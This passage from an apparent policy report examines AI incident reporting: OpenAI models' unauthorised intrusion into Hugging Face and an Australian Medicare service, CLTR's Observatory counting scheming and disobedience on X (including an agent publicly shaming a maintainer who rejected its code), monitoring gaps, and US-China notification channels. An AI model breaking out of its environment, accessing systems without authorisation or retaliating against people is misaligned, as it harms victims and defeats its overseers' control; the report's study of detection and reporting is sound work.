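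The timeline matters most for incident reporting. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected its own models to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

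OpenAI therefore disclosed the incident publicly one day after it learned what had happened. As with Anthropic's false police tip, most of the delay was in detecting the incident, and no reporting deadline would have sped that up.

An earlier episode makes a better case for a mandate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an OpenAI team had seen signs of unauthorised messaging and internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messaging or its significance, and testing resumed. If the law had required reports of such behaviour, somebody at OpenAI would have had to decide whether to report what the team had seen. The people responsible for security might then have heard about it around six weeks before the intrusion, although a reporting duty can't help when nobody at a company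 notices the problem.

The threshold for such a duty would be hard to set. Michael Parekh's *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) cites an Axios report that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. No agency could investigate that many, and the federal evaluation centre, with roughly $10 million a year, would struggle even to read them.

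To address the detection problem, Scanlon and Egan want companies to tell government about their monitoring systems, security practices and evaluation procedures as well as their incidents. Officials could then judge whether a company that reports no incidents is safe or just not looking for them. This is probably the most useful part of their proposal, and the 2025 report had nothing so specific.

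The aftermath also supports the case for subpoena power. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and METR called this access an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed signs in May. A board with subpoena power could have set its own dates. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the worst. That would be quicker to arrange than a new federal board, but companies would presumably still control what the researchers saw.

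### CLTR's plan for Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience began with a more modest plan. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting* (2024), argued that Britain's technology department had no up-to-date picture of AI failures, and that existing regulators would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. He made three recommendations:

- The government should create a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI in public services, perhaps by extending the existing standard under which public bodies disclose their algorithms.
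- It should ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are.
- The technology department should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

None of this requires a general mandate on companies. The government can tell its own departments to report without waiting for a law. Its mistakes can be serious, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits. It would also learn how to run a reporting system before imposing one on anyone else. But reports from public services would reveal very little about what happens inside an AI company.

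### The Loss of Control Observatory

CLTR has since tried to find incidents without waiting for reports. Its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, searches public posts on X for cases where an AI system deceived its user or acted against instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

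The researchers collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post out of nine for evidence of "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user did not intend) or related behaviour. The researchers instructed it to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. In all, 895 posts scored five or more, which came to 698 incidents after duplicates were removed.

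To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model scored about as consistently as a human expert, although 52 posts is a small sample.

Most of the incidents were minor or had only partial evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored five, one scored eight and none scored nine. In the case that scored eight, an AI agent offered a code change to a widely used software library and, when the volunteer maintainer rejected it, published a blog post shaming him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents. Their count includes behaviour that was disobedient but not covert, so not all 698 were cases of scheming.

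The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the initial screen increased by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. This suggests that growing discussion on X doesn't explain the whole increase in incidents.

The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which relays findings that CLTR shared with the Guardian, presents July as a record. But the daily rate was almost the same in February and March, when the researchers counted 319 incidents in 32 days. Unless the method changed, July looks more like a return to that level after a quiet June than a new surge.

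Even a clear rise would not show that AI systems misbehave more often. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks people gave to AI agents, and posts on X don't provide that number. If twice as many people use agents, incidents could double even though each agent behaves as before. The counts also depend on who uses X, whether they take screenshots and what they find worth posting. Some posts may be fake or exaggerated despite the screening. Users are also less likely to post about behaviour that a system conceals well. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems and compare the Observatory to Britain's scheme for collecting patients' reports of drug side effects, where individual reports may be unreliable but patterns are still useful.

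The comparison seems fair. The Observatory needs no legal powers or cooperation from companies, and it covers every developer's products. It could in principle find an incident within minutes, and it can record cases that news-based databases tend to miss. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so a database built from news stories can record more than 300 incidents as one. But the Observatory could not have found OpenAI's problem in May, because no member of the public witnessed it.

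### Where the designs part

| Design | Compulsion | Recipient | Scope | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxton and colleagues | None | NIST | Incidents and hazards of any kind | Left to reporters |
| Wei and Heim | Mandates mainly for severe harm, with voluntary channels | Regulators for accountability, others for learning | Safety and rights incidents from general-purpose AI | Not covered |
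| Egan and colleagues | Only if voluntary sharing fails | Federal evaluation centre; review board for investigations | National security risks | Whistleblowers |
| CNAS, July 2026 | Mandatory | Federal government | Includes internal models | Companies describe their monitoring |
| CLTR | None on companies | UK technology department | Government's own AI first; public posts on X | Outside search |

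These researchers disagree about mandatory reporting less than the labels "mandatory" and "voluntary" suggest. Even the supporters of mandates want voluntary channels, and the 2025 CNAS report accepted a mandate in principle. They mainly disagree about how much companies would volunteer, and the railroad scheme and the OpenAI case both give reasons for pessimism. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion promptly, but only after an outside victim had made it public.

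Who should receive incident reports depends on what happens to the reports afterwards. An agency without enforcement powers reassures companies only if it keeps their reports from agencies that have such powers, which the voluntary hub doesn't promise to do. A legal bar on using reports for enforcement, as in the Moran bill, could make it less important who receives them, but would also give up some of the accountability that regulators exist to provide.

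Scope and detection are harder to reconcile. CNAS worries most about incidents inside companies, which only the developer can see, while CLTR's Observatory collects only what users choose to post. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. None of these designs sets a minimum standard for how closely a developer must monitor its own models, though CSET's proposed flight recorder comes closest.

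## Whether these designs could extend to rival states

The designs described so far are almost entirely domestic. None of CSET's four recommendations concerns sharing reports with other governments, and CLTR wrote for the British government. Egan and colleagues, writing for CNAS, go furthest. They want the United States to harmonise its AI policies with allies and partners, but their ninth and last recommendation also covers rivals. In it, they call on Washington to engage other countries, "including adversaries, on best practices for real-time AI incident response". For China they suggest a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which officials talk with academics and industry experts.

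This is more modest than it may sound, because two governments can compare how they contain incidents without telling each other about any actual incident. People who talk about cooperating with China on AI incidents could mean any of four things, which need very different amounts of trust:

- agreeing on definitions, so that both governments mean the same thing by "incident" or "loss of control"
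- exchanging practice, such as how each country runs its reporting system or shuts down a runaway agent
- urgent notification, where one government warns the other about a particular incident that has crossed the border or might do so
- routine exchange of reports, so that both countries can study the same cases

CNAS recommends an exchange of practice, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests the same. The RAND commentary lists incident reporting among the safer topics to discuss with Beijing. RAND is concerned that technical work on safety often helps people build more capable systems too. For example, a test that measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to carry them out. Discussing how to run a reporting system gives away much less. RAND also thinks the United States could learn from China,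 since all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of incident reporting.

RAND does not propose that the two countries send each other the incident reports. A report can contain the kind of technical detail that RAND wants to protect, so its argument for discussing reporting systems doesn't apply to sharing the reports themselves.

### The case for telling a rival

In June 2026, a model from the American company OpenAI got into non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

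Australia is an ally and could reasonably believe that this was an accident. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, investigators there would have found an intrusion by an American company's software and had little reason to believe that the US government had not ordered it.

The best argument for extending incident reporting to rival states is that it could stop one from mistaking a technical event for an attack, and this argument specifically supports urgent notification. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that either the United States or China could make this mistake because they have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, argues in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that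 the two countries don't need to trust each other before setting up notification, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Sun wants named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

Governments have agreed to something similar for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement for about two days, and by then a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a treaty on how countries can ask each other for emergency help and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Convention requires a country to warn others if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for their safety. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it.

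The treaty requires quite limited information. A country must report the time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, the characteristics and likely development of the release, and the protective measures under way. Countries do not have to disclose a reactor's design, and they can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

A less famous 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is probably the better model for AI. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Either side could also request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents. A similar right could be very useful for AI, where detection is slow. The US government would have had nothing to report until OpenAI connected the Hugging Face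 intrusion to its own models, but a foreign victim with the right to ask whether the intrusion came from the United States might have prompted an earlier search.

RAND draws on another Cold War case to argue for starting talks early. The United States shared technology for permissive action links, which help a government keep control over its own nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, because safer Soviet weapons also made Americans safer. Earlier contact between experts from the two countries made this easier. The United States had no comparable history with China or Pakistan, which hindered sharing even though other circumstances tended to favour it. If AI is similar, meetings now about reporting procedures could be worthwhile just for the contacts they create.

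### The case against

The most direct objection to extending these designs to rival states is that incident reports reveal weaknesses and capabilities. A useful report on a model that escaped its test environment would describe the flaw it used and the safeguard that failed. A rival could exploit the same flaw before the company fixed it, or learn what the model can do.

US officials have specific reasons to worry about this. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to take output from American models for use in their own. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

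One reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same things anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but thinks even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

Sharing reports with rival states could also make domestic reporting worse. Companies already worry about regulators and plaintiffs reading their reports, and a developer that thought the Chinese government might read its report too would presumably write a vaguer one.

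A rival may also withhold or falsify information. The nuclear treaty has not prevented disputes over this. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive isotope, ruthenium-106, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source. The levels abroad were so low that it is debatable whether the duty to notify applied. Other countries at least knew that something had happened, because fallout drifts across borders and can be measured. An AI agent leaves traces mainly on the machines it touches, and the victim may be unable to tell whose model it was, as Hugging Face was.

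States sometimes don't answer when a rival tries to contact them. Lim and Kok recall that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. False messages may be a more serious problem than unanswered ones. A government that can use the channel to report that its AI model acted without authorization can also claim this after a deliberate attack. That would give attackers an excuse and might delay the victim's response.

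Critics also worry that talks about incident notification could lead to restrictions on development that bind only one side. In the United States, journalists, whistleblowers and outside researchers have some chance of exposing an incident that a company or agency failed to report. Their counterparts in China have much less chance of doing so, so the United States might comply with such restrictions more fully than China.

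Beijing has the opposite fear, and has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would set its own best practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Each government can see the talks as a way for the other to slow it down, so a notification channel probably has a better chance if negotiators keep it separate from any discussion of limits on development.

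The objections are strongest against routine exchange of reports, which would give a rival a growing record of failures, with no good way to check the reports it sends in return. They are weak against shared definitions. Urgent notification falls in between. A rival could abuse it, but a first message can leave out almost everything about how a model works. The victim can also compare the sender's account with its own logs, whereas without a channel it would have to guess what happened.

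### Which parts of the designs could cross a border

None of these organisations has sorted its own design by what a rival could share, so the sorting here is this report's own analysis.

Much of each design depends on a common legal authority. A US agency can fine an American company for failing to report, and a review board with subpoena power can demand its logs, but neither has that power over a company in Hangzhou. Similarly, the Moran bill's limits on using reports as evidence could not bind a Chinese court. Aviation-style immunity, confidential hubs and flight recorders that an investigator can open also rely on one government that can keep or enforce a promise. The EU can apply a single reporting law in many countries because its members share a legislature and a court, which the United States and China do not.

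The contents of a report are easier to extend to rival states. For each of the nine components of CSET's template, the table shows what one government could tell a rival within hours of an incident.

| Component | Could it go to a rival? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Yes | Both sides need the same definition of a near miss |
| Type of harm | Mostly | Physical and economic harm are easy to agree on; harm to human rights is not |
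| Mechanism of harm | Broad category only | "Malfunction" is safe to share, but the method a model used is not |
| Severity factors | Yes, as rough estimates | Early figures are often wrong |
| Technical information | No | Reveals capabilities and trade secrets |
| Context and circumstances | Time, place and sector | Existing safeguards should stay out |
| Entities and individuals | Those affected in the other country | Naming the developer may expose it to retaliation |
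| Incident response | Whether anyone has contained the incident | Details of the repair may reveal the flaw |
| Ethical impact | Not needed | Too slow for a warning |

CSET designed the template for learning from incidents, so it has no field for whether a government directed the system's actions and no simple field for whether the system is still active. A warning to a rival would need both. In the case of the imaginary Chinese ministry, a useful first message might include the time an AI agent left a company's test environment, the name of the server it entered, a statement that no US agency directed it, and whether the company has shut down every copy. The message would probably also need network addresses so that the ministry could find the traces. It wouldn't need to name the model or describe its safeguards.

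The two governments would also need a threshold for reporting. If every odd action by a model counted, the number of reports would make the channel useless. The nuclear treaty covers only accidents that could matter for safety in another country. An equivalent rule for AI would cover an agent loose in a Chinese hospital's network and exclude a chatbot's bad advice to an American user. The Hugging Face intrusion would be harder to classify. The victim was an American company, but Chinese developers also publish models on its site, so tampering there could have affected users in China.

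Even a well-drafted threshold would not help if the government never heard about the incident. Without a general federal reporting duty, companies could choose not to give Washington the warnings it had promised to pass on. China is better placed on paper, at least for cyber incidents, because its network operators must report serious ones. The United States can't impose compulsory reporting on a rival, but it may need such a requirement at home before it can keep a promise to notify one.

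### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman did not mention AI incidents in that statement.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

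Beijing accepted within the week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the outcome at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents its wording alongside the Chinese State Council's. Both texts establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

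The texts differ on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, however, calls it AI throughout. The difference may be only in presentation, but it is a poor start for shared definitions.

Separately, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The military might well be the first to learn of an AI incident that looked like an attack, so officials would need to decide which channel to use.

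Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he hoped to work with China on a risk-notification channel, and to exchange norms for testing large models, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week. A week after the speech, EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, who suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust could hold back even these.

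Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

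Bessent gave the most specific outcome the next day, when he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the Xinhua account nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions the incident channel. Xinhua also omits the military agreement, so the evidence for it is mainly Bessent's statement.

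By early December, the two governments had agreed to create a channel, but neither appears to have published a contact point or a threshold, or to have reported using the channel. It is also unclear whether the November exchange was a separate meeting or whether the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen replaced it.

The choice of negotiators may be part of the difficulty. Fudan University, citing Reuters, says that the two countries' trade teams now do most of the coordination on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. It helps that trade officials meet often, but they are unlikely to be the right people to reach at night about an agent inside a power company's network. A channel that depends on them could also suffer whenever trade relations do. The United States tightened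 its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a notification mechanism, but questioned whether they would use it effectively. He also noted that the plan gives the private sector no role, although companies would usually be the first to know that one of their models had escaped their control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
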